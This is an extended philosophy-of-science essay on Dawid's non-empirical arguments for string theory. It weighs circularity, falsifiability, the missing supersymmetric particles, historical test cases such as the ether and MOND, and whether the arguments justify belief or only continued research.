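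Arguments can depend on each other without being circular. If two strangers vouch for each other's honesty and nobody else knows either of them, we have learned nothing about whether they are honest. Suppose instead that both saw a getaway car, which was equally likely to be any of ten colours. Each has an even chance of having seen it clearly, and otherwise names a colour at random. When the first witness says the car was red, the probability of red rises from 10 to 55 per cent. When the second independently says the same, it rises to 93 per cent, and the probability that each witness saw the car clearly rises from 50 to 85 per cent. Each witness makes the other more credible, and this is not circular because each contributed an observation.

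Dawid's arguments can work in the same way. The failed search for rivals to string theory helps to decide which past theories to compare it with. This step assumes only that nobody has found a rival, not the conclusion that rivals are scarce. The historical record then shows how theories in that position have fared. None of the arguments takes its own conclusion as a premise, so Dawid has good reason to say in his 2020 reply that the approach is coherent.

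However, the witnesses have to be independent. If there is an even chance that the second merely repeated the first, the probability of red falls from 93 to 64 per cent. The community that reports no rivals to string theory also has a large influence on judgements about which earlier theories had no rivals and which explanations were unexpected. If group pressure distorts one of these judgements, it could easily distort the others, and a third argument of the same kind would not help much.

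Chall is also right that failure can spread. Losing the record would be especially damaging because it is the part of the scheme that draws on experiment.

The contents of that record are disputed. In *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, Ruiz de Olano describes a theory of the strong force that the physicist Jun Jon Sakurai proposed in 1960. Sakurai could not derive quantitative predictions from it, so he defended it mainly by pointing to other things it explained. He also admitted that it had serious theoretical problems, which kept it from being viable as it stood. Dawid treats the use of such arguments in developing the standard model as support for his account. If physicists sometimes used them for theories they knew to be unworkable, the standard model's success is weaker evidence that the arguments pick out viable theories.

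None of this makes Dawid's reasoning strictly circular. But the group-judgement charge still holds, as does a weaker form of Chall's, because the three arguments rely too much on the same people's opinions. Evidence from outside the community would help answer both charges. The geometers who checked the curve count were outside it, but their check could not reveal rivals to string theory.

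## Could such an assessment ever count against a theory?

People who all think alike might keep trusting their theory whatever happened. Some critics say that no observation could ever refute string theory, and others say that anyone who uses Dawid's arguments will always find something in a theory's favour. These complaints are independent. Experimenters might one day test string theory even if Dawid's arguments were worthless, and a good method of assessment could count heavily against a theory that nobody can test.

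### Can string theory be refuted?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" qualifies, because a single black swan would refute it. Popper also wanted to stop people from rescuing theories by adding convenient assumptions. According to *MOND and Methodology* (Merritt 2022), Popper's rules require that theories gain content as they change, and that scientists accept a new theory only if experiments confirm some of its novel predictions.

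Ellis and Silk apply Popper's criterion by asking string theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to give it up. If none would, they write, "it is not a scientific theory". They note that if the LHC keeps finding no supersymmetric particles, supporters can always reply that the particles are too heavy for it. Woit makes a slightly different complaint in Nautilus' *Is It Time to Embrace Unverified Theories*. He says a theory can fail either by predicting something false or by becoming "an empty idea that predicts nothing", and he thinks string theory has failed in the second way.

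Dawid's arguments apply only to theories that make predictions, so he doesn't reject falsifiability. He and De Baerdemaeker distinguish theories that could never make real predictions from theories that physicists don't yet understand well enough to test. They put Ptolemy's astronomy in the first group, because astronomers could fit any planetary motion by adding more circles.

String theorists can say that their theory is unfinished. Someone who had its full equations and knew how the extra dimensions curl up could in principle calculate what happens at the Planck energy. This satisfies Popper's criterion, but it doesn't answer Ellis and Silk, who want to know what would change supporters' minds. Supporters could call the theory unfinished indefinitely.

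Nowry (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, imagines physicists who deliberately design an untestable theory and then defend it with arguments like Dawid's. He admits that this is far-fetched. But Dawid's conditions allow theories whose predictions can't be tested, and exclude only those that make no predictions even when fully understood.

### Gains and losses must balance

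Dawid's arguments can count against a theory, because probability theory requires it. Our confidence in a theory now must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If $F$ is the failure to find a rival, then

$$P(T)=P(T|F)\,P(F)+P(T|\neg F)\,P(\neg F)$$

If finding no rival raises the theory's probability, finding one has to lower it. In one of the earlier examples, physicists had an even chance of missing every existing rival, and their failure to find one raised the probability of $T$ from 0.18 to 0.245. Finding a rival would have shown that $T$ had alternatives and lowered its probability to 0.10. Before the search, the chance of finding no rival was 0.55, so the average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances, is $0.55\times0.245+0.45\times0.10\approx0.18$, the probability $T$ started with.

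The balance also means that a large gain requires a serious risk of loss. If physicists had only a 10 per cent chance of missing every rival, they would have had an 81 per cent chance of finding one, and finding none would raise $T$ to 0.52. If they had a 90 per cent chance of missing them all, they would have had only a 9 per cent chance of finding one, and finding none would raise $T$ by about 0.01.

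The unexpected explanation argument carries a similar risk. Suppose a theory in the earlier field of twelve problems solves only the problem that physicists built it to solve. This result would be about 86 times as likely if there were 1,200 possible theories as if there were three, so it would be strong evidence that the theory has many rivals.

Dawid accepts the same principle for the meta-inductive argument. In his letter to *Inference*, he writes that when experiments refute a theory that physicists trusted on non-empirical grounds, trust in those grounds should fall too. He thinks this possibility makes the method scientifically legitimate. But he admits that the method cannot be checked this way for the multiverse, since nobody can find out whether it works for claims that are untestable in principle. String theory should be testable eventually, though perhaps only in the very distant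 future, so for now any check on the method has to come from other theories.

In practice, supporters can avoid this loss of support by adding requirements until no other theory counts as a rival. Ellis and Silk could adapt their question and ask Dawid what another theory would have to achieve before string theorists called it an alternative.

### When the mathematics goes wrong

Rickles's argument has to carry a risk as well. In the earlier illustration, a surprising mathematical success raised the probability that string theory describes our world from 0.1 to 0.167. If the result had been wrong, the probability would have fallen to

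$$\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.46}\approx0.022$$

For a while in 1991, such an assessment seemed to count against string theory, because the geometers' first count of the cubics contradicted the physicists' number. If the geometers had been right, physicists could have blamed their rule for strings that wrap a curve several times, which they had derived only roughly. Suppose that allowing for such mistakes lowers the chance that a sound formalism gives the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6. A wrong prediction would then reduce the probability that the formalism is sound only to 0.064, while a right one would still raise it to 0.16. The availability of this excuse would therefore weaken Rickles's argument very little.

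If mathematical fertility counts for a theory, a long period without new mathematics should also count against it, though the theory would lose support gradually. Suppose that a fertile theory produces a striking result every ten years on average and an infertile one every fifty, and that we start with an even chance that the theory is fertile. One barren year lowers that chance only to 48 per cent, but 20 barren years lower it to 17 per cent. For this to be a real test, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as a striking result and how much work has to go into looking for one.

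### The missing supersymmetric particles

The search for supersymmetric particles is the best available test of whether unfavorable results change physicists' confidence in a theory. Supersymmetry pairs each matter particle with a partner of the type that carries forces, and each force carrier with a partner of the matter type. If the partners are light enough, their effects on the mass of the Higgs boson nearly cancel those of the known particles, which would explain why the Higgs is not far heavier. The cancellation becomes less complete as the partners get heavier, so physicists who trusted naturalness expected the LHC to find the partners.

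Rovelli lists supersymmetric particles among string theorists' failed predictions. His list also includes black holes at CERN, departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, and a negative cosmological constant, whereas the accelerating expansion of the universe points to a positive one. He adds promises that string theorists have not kept, such as calculating all the parameters of the standard model. Rovelli is a critic of string theory, and not everything on his list followed from the theory itself. The prediction of black holes at CERN, for example, also assumed that some extra dimensions are unusually large. But many string theorists did expect supersymmetric particles at the LHC.

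Teams working with the LHC's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, have found none. Using data from collisions between 2015 and 2018, they ruled out partners of the gluon up to about 2,300 GeV and partners of the top quark up to about 1,300 GeV, in the scenarios that are easiest to test. The limits are weaker if the new particles have nearly equal masses, because their decays then release little energy for the detectors to record. Nowry considers supersymmetry at these energies ruled out "for all intents and purposes", which goes slightly too far given these gaps. But he reports that many of its supporters have moved on to other subjects.

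Rovelli argues that each failed expectation must lower string theory's probability, because a success would have raised it. He thinks the failure to find the expected particles should have lowered it "dramatically", and he is astonished that Polchinski still put the probability at 98.5 per cent.

The usual reply is that string theory requires supersymmetry, but not at energies the LHC can reach. Nowry reports that Dawid says this too.

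The strength of this reply depends on what string theorists expected beforehand. In the table, we assume that the LHC had a 30 per cent chance of finding supersymmetric particles if string theory is false. The first column gives the chance of finding them if string theory is true.

| Chance of discovery if string theory is true | Discovery, starting from 50% | No discovery, starting from 50% | No discovery, starting from 98.5% |
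|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 12.5% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 41.7% | 97.9% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 98.5% |

Rovelli's word "dramatically" fits the top row. Someone who thinks the failure made no difference must accept the bottom row, in which a discovery would have made no difference either. Nowry notes that Dawid expected a discovery of supersymmetry at these energies to further support his three arguments. If so, the failure to find it must weaken them at least somewhat.

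Polchinski could have taken the evidence into account and still been 98.5 per cent confident, because people who start out nearly certain can remain confident despite a lot of contrary evidence. Even in the top row, someone who ended at 98.5 per cent would only have had to start at about 99.8 per cent. Rovelli does not say how confident Polchinski was before the LHC began its search, so we can't tell how far his confidence fell. The more natural question is whether anyone had good reason to be so confident at the start.

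The failure is harder to dismiss as evidence about Dawid's method. Besides helping with the mass of the Higgs boson, supersymmetry made the strengths of the three forces other than gravity meet almost exactly at very high energy, and it supplied a candidate for dark matter. Physicists therefore had what looked like unexpected explanations, and some argued that nothing else could explain the Higgs mass satisfactorily. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid themselves call this a failed no-alternatives argument.

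The earlier record held five successes and one failure, grand unification. Adding the failure of supersymmetry lowers the estimated success rate from 75 to 67 per cent, or from 50 to 40 per cent if the standard model counts as a single success. Dawid could object that experiments may still find the particles, or that supersymmetry had too many known rivals to belong in the record.

De Baerdemaeker and Dawid suggest that the argument failed because it required a theory to remove fine-tuning, the need for quantities to cancel almost exactly. Such problems often have solutions at a quite different level of description, so a theory can be viable without solving them. The diagnosis is sensible, but they made it after the LHC had failed to find the particles. If supporters can reject a requirement whenever an argument based on it fails, the method's record will never get worse. Supporters would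 need to decide before the experiments which requirements are reliable.

### How often would a bad theory pass?

In his 2020 reply to critics, Dawid maintains that his approach is "sufficiently discriminating" to be informative about a theory's viability. Nowry shows what this requires by comparing the approach to a breath test for drunk drivers. Suppose that 10 per cent of the theories in a field succeed, that all of these pass Dawid's test, and that 25 per cent of the others pass too. Of every 1,000 theories, 100 successful and 225 unsuccessful ones would pass, so a theory that passes would have only a 31 per cent chance of success.

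Nowry presents this as an objection, but in his example passing the test still triples a theory's chances of being good. If only 5 per cent of bad theories passed, a theory that passed would have a 69 per cent chance of being good, which most people would find significant. So we need to know how often Dawid's arguments support bad theories. Philosophers have tried the arguments on several theories besides string theory.

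### Cosmic inflation

Inflation is the hypothesis that the universe expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of a second near its beginning. Most cosmologists favour it, but in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, the philosopher William Wolf applies all three of Dawid's arguments to inflation and finds no compelling case for it at present.

Inflation does best on the criterion of unexpected explanation. The physicist Alan Guth came across it while working out what grand unified theories implied for the early universe, and quickly realised that it would solve some old puzzles. For example, the faint radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.73 degrees above absolute zero in every direction, varying by only about one part in 100,000. In the standard big bang theory, most of the regions that sent this radiation could never have been in contact,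 so their matching temperatures are puzzling. If inflation happened, these regions were close together before the expansion separated them. Physicists then found that inflation would also stretch tiny quantum fluctuations into the uneven patches of matter from which galaxies grew.

Wolf finds the no alternatives argument inconclusive. In several rival theories, the universe contracted before it began to expand, and a slow contraction would also have smoothed it out. These theories often need complicated additions to avoid instabilities. But some predict hardly any gravitational waves from the early universe, which fits the failure to detect them, while the simplest models of inflation predicted more. Inflation is also a family of theories, and one survey counts 74 models of the simplest type alone.

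Wolf considers the meta-inductive argument even weaker. Unlike the standard model without the Higgs mechanism, the big bang theory without inflation contradicts no known fact if the universe began in a sufficiently special state. Inflation explains that state better, but Wolf considers this a reason to pursue the theory, not strong evidence for it. He adds that detecting the right sort of gravitational waves from the early universe could make the argument much stronger.

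Wolf's verdict shows that someone who takes Dawid's method seriously can use it to reach an unfavourable conclusion about inflation, a popular theory. But Dawid and the philosopher C. D. McCoy had already applied the meta-inductive argument to it and reached a more favourable conclusion. They cited physicists' success with similar fields in particle physics and in applying general relativity far beyond the conditions in which anyone had tested it. The method can distinguish between theories, but the result depends a good deal on who applies it.

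### Modified gravity

Mordehai Milgrom proposed MOND, the rival to dark matter, in 1983 to explain why stars in the outer parts of galaxies move so fast. In his theory, Newton's laws fail when accelerations are far below $a_0\approx1.2\times10^{-10}$ metres per second squared. The acceleration $a$ at a distance $R$ from a galaxy of mass $M$ then satisfies

$$\frac{a^2}{a_0}=\frac{GM}{R^2}$$

A star in a circular orbit at speed $V$ has an acceleration of $V^2/R$. Substituting this gives

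$$V^4=GMa_0$$

The distance $R$ has disappeared, so the outer stars should all move at the same speed, which is roughly what astronomers observe. Milgrom designed the theory to give this result. But the formula also implies that the outer stars of a galaxy with 16 times as much ordinary matter should move twice as fast, and astronomers later found that galaxies follow this rule closely. Merritt, who defends MOND, sees successes like this as the confirmed novel predictions that Popper demanded.

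De Baerdemaeker and Dawid deny that unexpected successes favour MOND over dark matter. Such successes may suggest that few theories remain undiscovered, but that would support both equally, since physicists have already proposed both.

MOND's defenders also argue that dark matter is not a proper rival, because astronomers can adjust its distribution to fit any galaxy. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reply that this reflects how little anyone knows about dark matter yet, and that later experiments could rule out particular versions of it. They accept that MOND's correct predictions are ordinary evidence in its favour. But MOND does badly with galaxy clusters and with the radiation from the early universe, where dark matter works well.

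These are good reasons, but they don't make this an independent test of Dawid's method. He and De Baerdemaeker started from most cosmologists' low opinion of MOND, and recognised that support for MOND would have been a problem for the method. A harder test would use theories whose reputation and later success or failure the judges did not know.

### Poincaré's ether

Nowry looks for a theory that would have passed Dawid's test but turned out to be wrong. His main candidate is the theory of the ether that Henri Poincaré had developed by 1905. If the earth moves through the ether at speed $v$, a beam of light should take longer to travel out and back along the direction of motion than across it. Over a distance $l$ each way, the two times are

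$$t_{\text{along}}=\frac{2l/c}{1-v^2/c^2},\qquad t_{\text{across}}=\frac{2l/c}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

Michelson and Morley looked for the difference in 1887 and did not find it. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by a factor of $\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, which makes the two times equal. The earth's speed around the sun is about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the shrinkage would be five parts in a billion.

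This looks like the sort of rescue Popper disliked, but the theory went on to explain more than Lorentz had intended. It accounted for an older formula for the speed of light in moving water, and Lorentz extended it to experiments on fast electrons. Poincaré then showed that its equations had a simple mathematical structure, which made the laws of electricity and magnetism the same for everyone in steady motion. Nowry compares these successes with three unexpected explanations that Dawid credits to string theory. He argues that if experiments had stopped and nobody like Einstein had lived, physicists could have used Dawid's reasoning to defend the ether. In fact, Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity made the ether unnecessary.

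According to Nowry, Dawid answers that ether theories succeeded because of their wave equation, which physicists kept. Dawid adds that the parts of string theory are too tightly connected for some to succeed while the rest fail. Nowry replies that before Einstein, nobody could see how to separate the ether from the rest of the theory either.

Dawid's definition of viability gives him a better answer. Poincaré and Einstein used the same equations to relate the measurements of observers in relative motion, so their theories agree about experiments like Michelson and Morley's. Poincaré's theory was therefore viable for those experiments, even though he still believed in an ether. Physicists who trusted it would have predicted the measurements correctly despite being wrong about the ether. They would also have had trouble claiming that it had no alternatives, because Max Abraham had a competing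 theory of the electron.

Another of Nowry's examples is more damaging. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed that moving glass or water partly drags the ether along, so that light inside gains a fraction

$$1-\frac{1}{N^2}$$

of the material's speed, where $N$ measures how much the material slows light down. For water, $N=1.33$ and the fraction is about 43 per cent. Fresnel wanted to explain why looking through glass does not change the apparent positions of stars in the way the earth's motion seemed to require. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau found that the formula also worked fairly well for light in flowing water. His result counted against the main rival theory, in which moving matter carries the ether along completely.

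Suppose that experiments had stopped around 1880. Fresnel's theory would have had an unexpected success and no strong rival, so it would have done well on two of Dawid's three arguments. Yet it wrongly predicted the result of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment. They were looking for an effect about 10⁴ times smaller than the ones that had supported Fresnel. By comparison, the Planck energy is about 10¹⁵ times higher than the LHC's energies.

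## Is it a reason to believe a theory or only to work on it?

A theory can deserve years of work without deserving belief. Fresnel's ether theory, for example, predicted a definite effect that Michelson and Morley looked for in 1887. The prediction was wrong, but the work on the theory was worthwhile, because the failure to find the effect led Lorentz to a formula that special relativity still uses. Some philosophers think Dawid's arguments can show at most that string theory deserves such work.

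### Working on a theory without believing it

Philosophers of science used to separate how scientists come up with a theory from how they justify it, and mostly studied justification. In 1977 Larry Laudan pointed to a stage in between, the "context of pursuit", in which scientists decide whether a theory is worth working on. Cabrera's *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* gives three differences between pursuing a theory and believing it. We can decide to pursue a theory, for example by applying for a grant, but we can't normally decide to believe one. It can be sensible to pursue ten incompatible hypotheses to find out which is right, but not to believe all ten. Scientists can also pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false.

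Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom is a well-known example of a theory that was worth pursuing but hard to believe. Bohr supposed that the electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits. According to the electrodynamics of the time, a circling electron should give off light continuously, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr simply assumed that this does not happen in the allowed orbits, although he went on using ordinary mechanics to calculate them. He could then derive the wavelength $\lambda$ of the light that hydrogen emits when its electron drops from orbit $n$ to orbit $m$:

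$$\frac{1}{\lambda}=R\left(\frac{1}{m^2}-\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

Bohr calculated the Rydberg constant, $R$, from the electron's mass and charge, the speed of light and Planck's constant. In his model, an electron that drops from the third orbit to the second emits light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which is the red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

Nobody could consistently believe both Bohr's model and electrodynamics, though Cabrera, citing the philosopher Peter Vickers, cautions that the model contradicts *itself* only in its later versions. Physicists were still right to pursue it. About twelve years later, quantum mechanics kept Bohr's energy levels and dropped his orbits.

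### Are the two sides confusing two questions?

Dawid concluded from string theorists' trust in their theory that physicists had begun to assess theories in a new way. Cabrera thinks the word "trust" is misleading, because it can mean either believing a theory or being committed to working on it. If Dawid means belief, he is saying that string theorists are confident in an unfinished theory, which most of them would deny on reflection. If he means commitment, there has been no such change, because science never had agreed standards for deciding what to work on.

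Cabrera finds that critics also confuse reasons to believe a theory with reasons to work on it. Woit was surprised that Leonard Susskind and other leading theorists did not treat string theory's lack of predictions as a reason to give it up, and chose to believe it instead. But a theory without predictions may be worth working on even if nobody should believe it yet. Other critics accept this. In 2005 Rovelli called string theory, along with his own loop quantum gravity, "courageous attempts that are worth pursuing but badly incomplete". Smolin also thinks string theory is worth studying, and complains mainly that it gets too much attention compared with other approaches.

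Cabrera doubts that Polchinski meant his figure of 98.5 per cent very seriously, although it looks like a clear statement of belief. In the paper that gives the figure, Polchinski wrote of Bayesian analysis that it is "not even one percent of the point", and said that the point was the fascinating physics left to explore. A reviewer of Cabrera's paper disagreed, saying that a generation of young physicists had learned to believe that string theory describes the world.

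Part of the quarrel may come from confusing reasons to believe a theory with reasons to pursue it, but Dawid understands the distinction. Cabrera acknowledges in a note that Dawid explicitly told the Munich workshop that his arguments are reasons to believe string theory, not just reasons to pursue it. He and Cabrera disagree about which kind of reason his arguments provide.

### Dawid's arguments as reasons to work

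Cabrera thinks all three arguments are better reasons to work on a theory than to believe it. If physicists know of only one theory that might explain something, it makes sense to keep working on it, even if it has serious problems. Strominger used the argument this way in 2010, when he called string theory the only student in the class and said that "if you flunk her you have to shut the school down".

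This version of the no alternatives argument is much harder to undermine. Even if loop quantum gravity counts as a rival to string theory, both can be worth pursuing. The chance that physicists have overlooked other theories made a big difference to how far the argument could support belief. It matters less here, because physicists can't work on a theory that nobody has thought of, even though they can look for one.

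Cabrera turns the meta-inductive argument into an argument by analogy. Scientists often choose ideas that resemble successful ones, as Ernest Rutherford did when he pictured the atom as a small solar system. Even if the new theory is wrong, an analogy can make it easier to derive predictions in an unfamiliar area, and it saves effort because people already know the methods.

On unexpected explanations, Cabrera points out that scientists want theories that explain a lot, even though such theories are often less probable. Newton's theory of gravity implies slightly corrected versions of Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies, along with much else. A theory cannot be more probable than what it implies, so Newton's theory cannot be more probable than these corrected laws. Yet physicists prefer it because it explains more. By contrast, the statement that opium puts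 people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" is almost certainly true but explains nothing.

Cabrera's comparison of Newton's theory with its own consequences shows that scientists want more than high probability. Dawid makes a different comparison, between a theory's probability before and after physicists discover that it explains more than they expected. Cabrera's argument doesn't show that such a discovery leaves the probability unchanged. The discovery could make a theory both more probable and more worth pursuing.

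### Useful mathematics from a false theory

In a note, Cabrera makes the same move with Rickles's argument. String theory's success in mathematics may be a good reason to continue working on it, whether or not it is a reason to believe it. A rough formula shows why this is plausible:

$$\text{value of the work}=pV+B-C$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the theory is viable, $V$ is the value of having a viable theory, $B$ is the expected value of anything else the work produces, and $C$ is the cost of the work. Mathematical fertility increases $B$ directly, even if it barely affects $p$. In the earlier illustration, a surprising mathematical success made it much more likely that string theory's formalism is sound, but only a little more likely that the theory describes our world. Someone who wants reliable techniques cares mainly about soundness.

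Many string theorists seem to have a reason to work on string theory whether or not they believe it. 4gravitons' *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?*, a physicist's blog post from 2016, reports that most string theorists use the theory to relate quantum field theories to one another and to find new ones. That work doesn't require string theory to be true, and often doesn't involve strings directly.

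Treating the curve count as a reason to pursue string theory therefore avoids most of the difficulties with treating it as evidence about nature. It may be an excellent reason for a mathematics department to hire string theorists. But an organisation that wants a quantum theory of gravity is interested mainly in $pV$, and useful geometry is a weak reason for it to prefer string theory to loop quantum gravity.

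A reason to work on string theory would partly satisfy Rickles. He says he knows that many string theorists regard their theory only as the best available approach, and that he wanted to show that this attitude is reasonable. But he also makes a claim about the theory's credibility, which a reason to work on it cannot establish.

### Disagreements about promise

Camilleri and Ritson (2015) examine how physicists on both sides argued and reach a conclusion similar to Cabrera's in *The role of heuristic appraisal in conflicting assessments of string theory*. They think people exaggerate the importance of the missing predictions. Much of the dispute concerns "heuristic appraisal", or judging how promising a theory is as a guide to further research. String theorists cite the problems they have solved as a sign that they are "on the right track", while critics question whether those problems are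 really solved.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin, whose notion of fertility was broader than Rickles's mathematical one, distinguished a physical theory's *proven* fertility from its *untested* fertility. Proven fertility is the theory's record: how well it has suggested the right changes at the right time, and whether it has extended to areas that nobody originally had in mind. Untested fertility is its potential for further development. In *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-Empirical Physics*, Ritson adapts the distinction but prefers to speak of past and future fertility, because even string theory's record is disputed and "proven" would be too strong.

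Background independence is one of her examples. In general relativity the geometry of space and time changes with the matter in it, and physicists generally agree that a quantum theory of gravity should preserve this feature. Smolin thinks string theory's chief weakness is that physicists describe strings as moving in a fixed space. Polchinski replied that the defect is only in the mathematical language, not in the physics. Rovelli wrote, "Let's not talk about hopes, let's talk about achievements", but Smolin and Polchinski disagree about what string theory has already achieved.

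Separating belief from pursuit would not settle a disagreement like this, because the answer affects both whether to believe the theory and whether to work on it. Ritson also points out that very few critics want all work on string theory to stop. If so, showing that the theory is worth pursuing does little to answer them.

### Dawid's reply

Dawid rejected the view that non-empirical arguments are only reasons to work on a theory, calling it incomplete in 2017. He agrees that physicists can have good reasons to work on a theory that have nothing to do with its viability. A young physicist might choose a popular theory to improve the chance of a job, or an obscure one to become a leader in the field. A research community might finish developing one theory before starting the slow search for another. But he argues that these reasons often favor different theories, and that they can settle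 which one to work on only if the competing theories are about equally likely to be viable. He concludes that the strongest reasons to work on a theory are signs that it is viable.

Cabrera objects that scientists can reasonably pursue theories they know to be false. A contradictory theory has a probability of zero, so a rule that theories are worth pursuing only if they have at least a 10 per cent chance of being true would exclude it, however useful it was. This is a good objection to tying pursuit to truth, but it has less force against Dawid, who speaks of viability partly because some very successful theories may be inconsistent. Bohr's model, for example, was viable for the main lines of hydrogen's spectrum, although it failed for helium.

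Sakurai is a harder case for Dawid, because he used an unexpected explanation argument for a theory of the strong force that he knew could not be right as it stood. Ruiz de Olano explains that the theory's symmetry required the force-carrying particles to have no mass, while Sakurai's explanations of the data required them to have mass. Sakurai called this "perhaps the most serious objection to our theory" and published anyway, partly hoping that someone else would have a clever idea about it. Among other puzzles, the theory could explain why pions and nucleons attract each other in some combinations and repel in others. Sakurai argued that if a theory makes ten correct yes-or-no predictions, the probability that this is luck is one in 1,024.

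Dawid could reply that Sakurai was hoping for a viable successor, and that physicists did later describe the strong force with a different theory of the same general type. Ruiz de Olano warns that counting a successor's success in a theory's favor would blur the line between confirming a theory and developing it. But nobody has the full equations of string theory, so Dawid can hardly avoid taking the probability that it is viable to mean the probability that some completed version of it will be.

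Dawid's other reply is that the probability matters even to people who aren't planning research. Medical researchers may need to know only which treatment to test next, because a promising hypothesis is of little use until it leads to a cure. But knowing that a comet impact probably killed the dinosaurs is valuable even if nobody can ever be certain. Fundamental physics also aims at knowledge, and physicists now wait more than a generation for a decisive experiment. Dawid thinks that ignoring everything between ignorance and certainty would misrepresent what they know.

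He is right that Cabrera's distinction does not remove the question of belief. Most people who wonder whether string theory is right will never work on it, so advice about pursuit doesn't help them. But wanting to know how likely the theory is to be right doesn't mean the available arguments are good enough to estimate it.

Dawid, writing in 2026, thinks string theorists have recently been talking about pursuit because they want to avoid giving the impression that they judge their theory by unusual standards, not because they have come to agree with Cabrera.

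### How many people should work on it?

Nearly everyone agrees that some physicists should work on string theory, so the practical question is how many. In *String theory under scrutiny*, Cartwright and Frigg approach this question using the ideas of Imre Lakatos, who judged a research programme by whether its theories improve over time. They list several ways a theory can improve, including making novel predictions, leading to new technologies, becoming simpler, and explaining and unifying more. They call string theory "not yet progressive" because it has made progress in explaining and unifying but too little in most of the other ways, whereas they find that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism progressed in all of them.

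Cabrera joins Rickles in accusing Cartwright and Frigg of confusing truth with promise. This is a little unfair, because Cartwright and Frigg also say that young programmes need lenient treatment and that string theory therefore "deserves to be pursued". Rickles has a better objection, which is that almost all research on quantum gravity would count as degenerating by their standard. But leniency towards young programmes cannot last for ever, and string theory was nearly 40 years old when Cartwright and Frigg wrote in 2007. They leave open how much to invest in it.

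Oriti argues in *No alternative to proliferation* for developing as many rival theories as possible, whether or not the favoured theory is in trouble. He says that rivals must be developed far enough to replace the favourite, not just tolerated. A rival can lead physicists to a test they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, or show that a discrepancy everyone had ignored is important. Individual physicists may stubbornly stick to their own theories, as long as the community keeps others going.

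Oriti also thinks physicists slip too easily from calling a theory "more promising" to calling it more likely to succeed in experiments. He would count a long failure to connect with observations against a theory's promise, without concluding that the theory is false. But he doesn't make as sharp a distinction as Cabrera does, because in practice physicists judge theories and change them at the same time.

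Dawid maintains that his view also favours research on alternatives, and an invented example shows how it could. Suppose that one theory has a 50 per cent chance of being viable, another has a 10 per cent chance, and at most one of them is. If a theory is viable, $n$ researchers have a probability of $1-2^{-n/10}$ of developing it far enough to test. With 100 researchers, $a$ of whom work on the more probable theory, the probability of success is

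$$0.5\left(1-2^{-a/10}\right)+0.1\left(1-2^{-(100-a)/10}\right)$$

If everyone works on the more probable theory, this is about 0.50. The best division is 62 researchers on that theory and 38 on the other, which gives 0.59. The favourite is five times as probable but should get fewer than twice as many researchers, because each extra researcher on a crowded theory adds less. (With only 20 researchers, all should work on the favourite.) So a physicist could fully accept Dawid's case for string theory and still agree with Smolin that it gets too large a share of the effort.

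### Telling belief from pursuit

4gravitons suggests judging what physicists believe by what they assume in their work rather than by what they say in public. If they believe string theory, some of them should be using it as a premise, so that their conclusions would fail if it were false. According to the post, almost nobody does this. A minority try to derive realistic particles from the theory, and they still look to experiment for confirmation. This is one physicist's impression, but others could check it by counting how many papers in a random sample of string theory papers depend on the theory being true of our world.

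Surveys could help too, by asking physicists at what odds they would bet on string theory's viability and, separately, what share of quantum gravity researchers should work on it. If physicists who gave higher odds also recommended much larger shares, that would fit Dawid's claim that the best reasons for pursuit are signs of viability. If many gave low odds but still recommended a large share, that would fit Cabrera's account better. Repeating the survey after a disappointment like the LHC's failure to find supersymmetric particles would also be informative, because such a result should lower a believer's odds but matters much less to someone who wants mathematical tools.

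These studies would show how physicists think, but not whether Dawid's arguments justify belief. To find that out, historians would have to ask whether each past theory that the arguments would have supported passed its later tests, and whether work on it led to something valuable even if it failed. The simplest grand unified theory, for example, failed its test, but Guth came across inflation while working out what such theories implied. If most of the theories failed their tests but led to something valuable, the arguments would be a good guide to what to work on but not to what to believe. Historians would have to ask the same questions about theories that Dawid's arguments would *not* have supported, because almost any theory may lead to something useful if enough talented people work on it for long enough.
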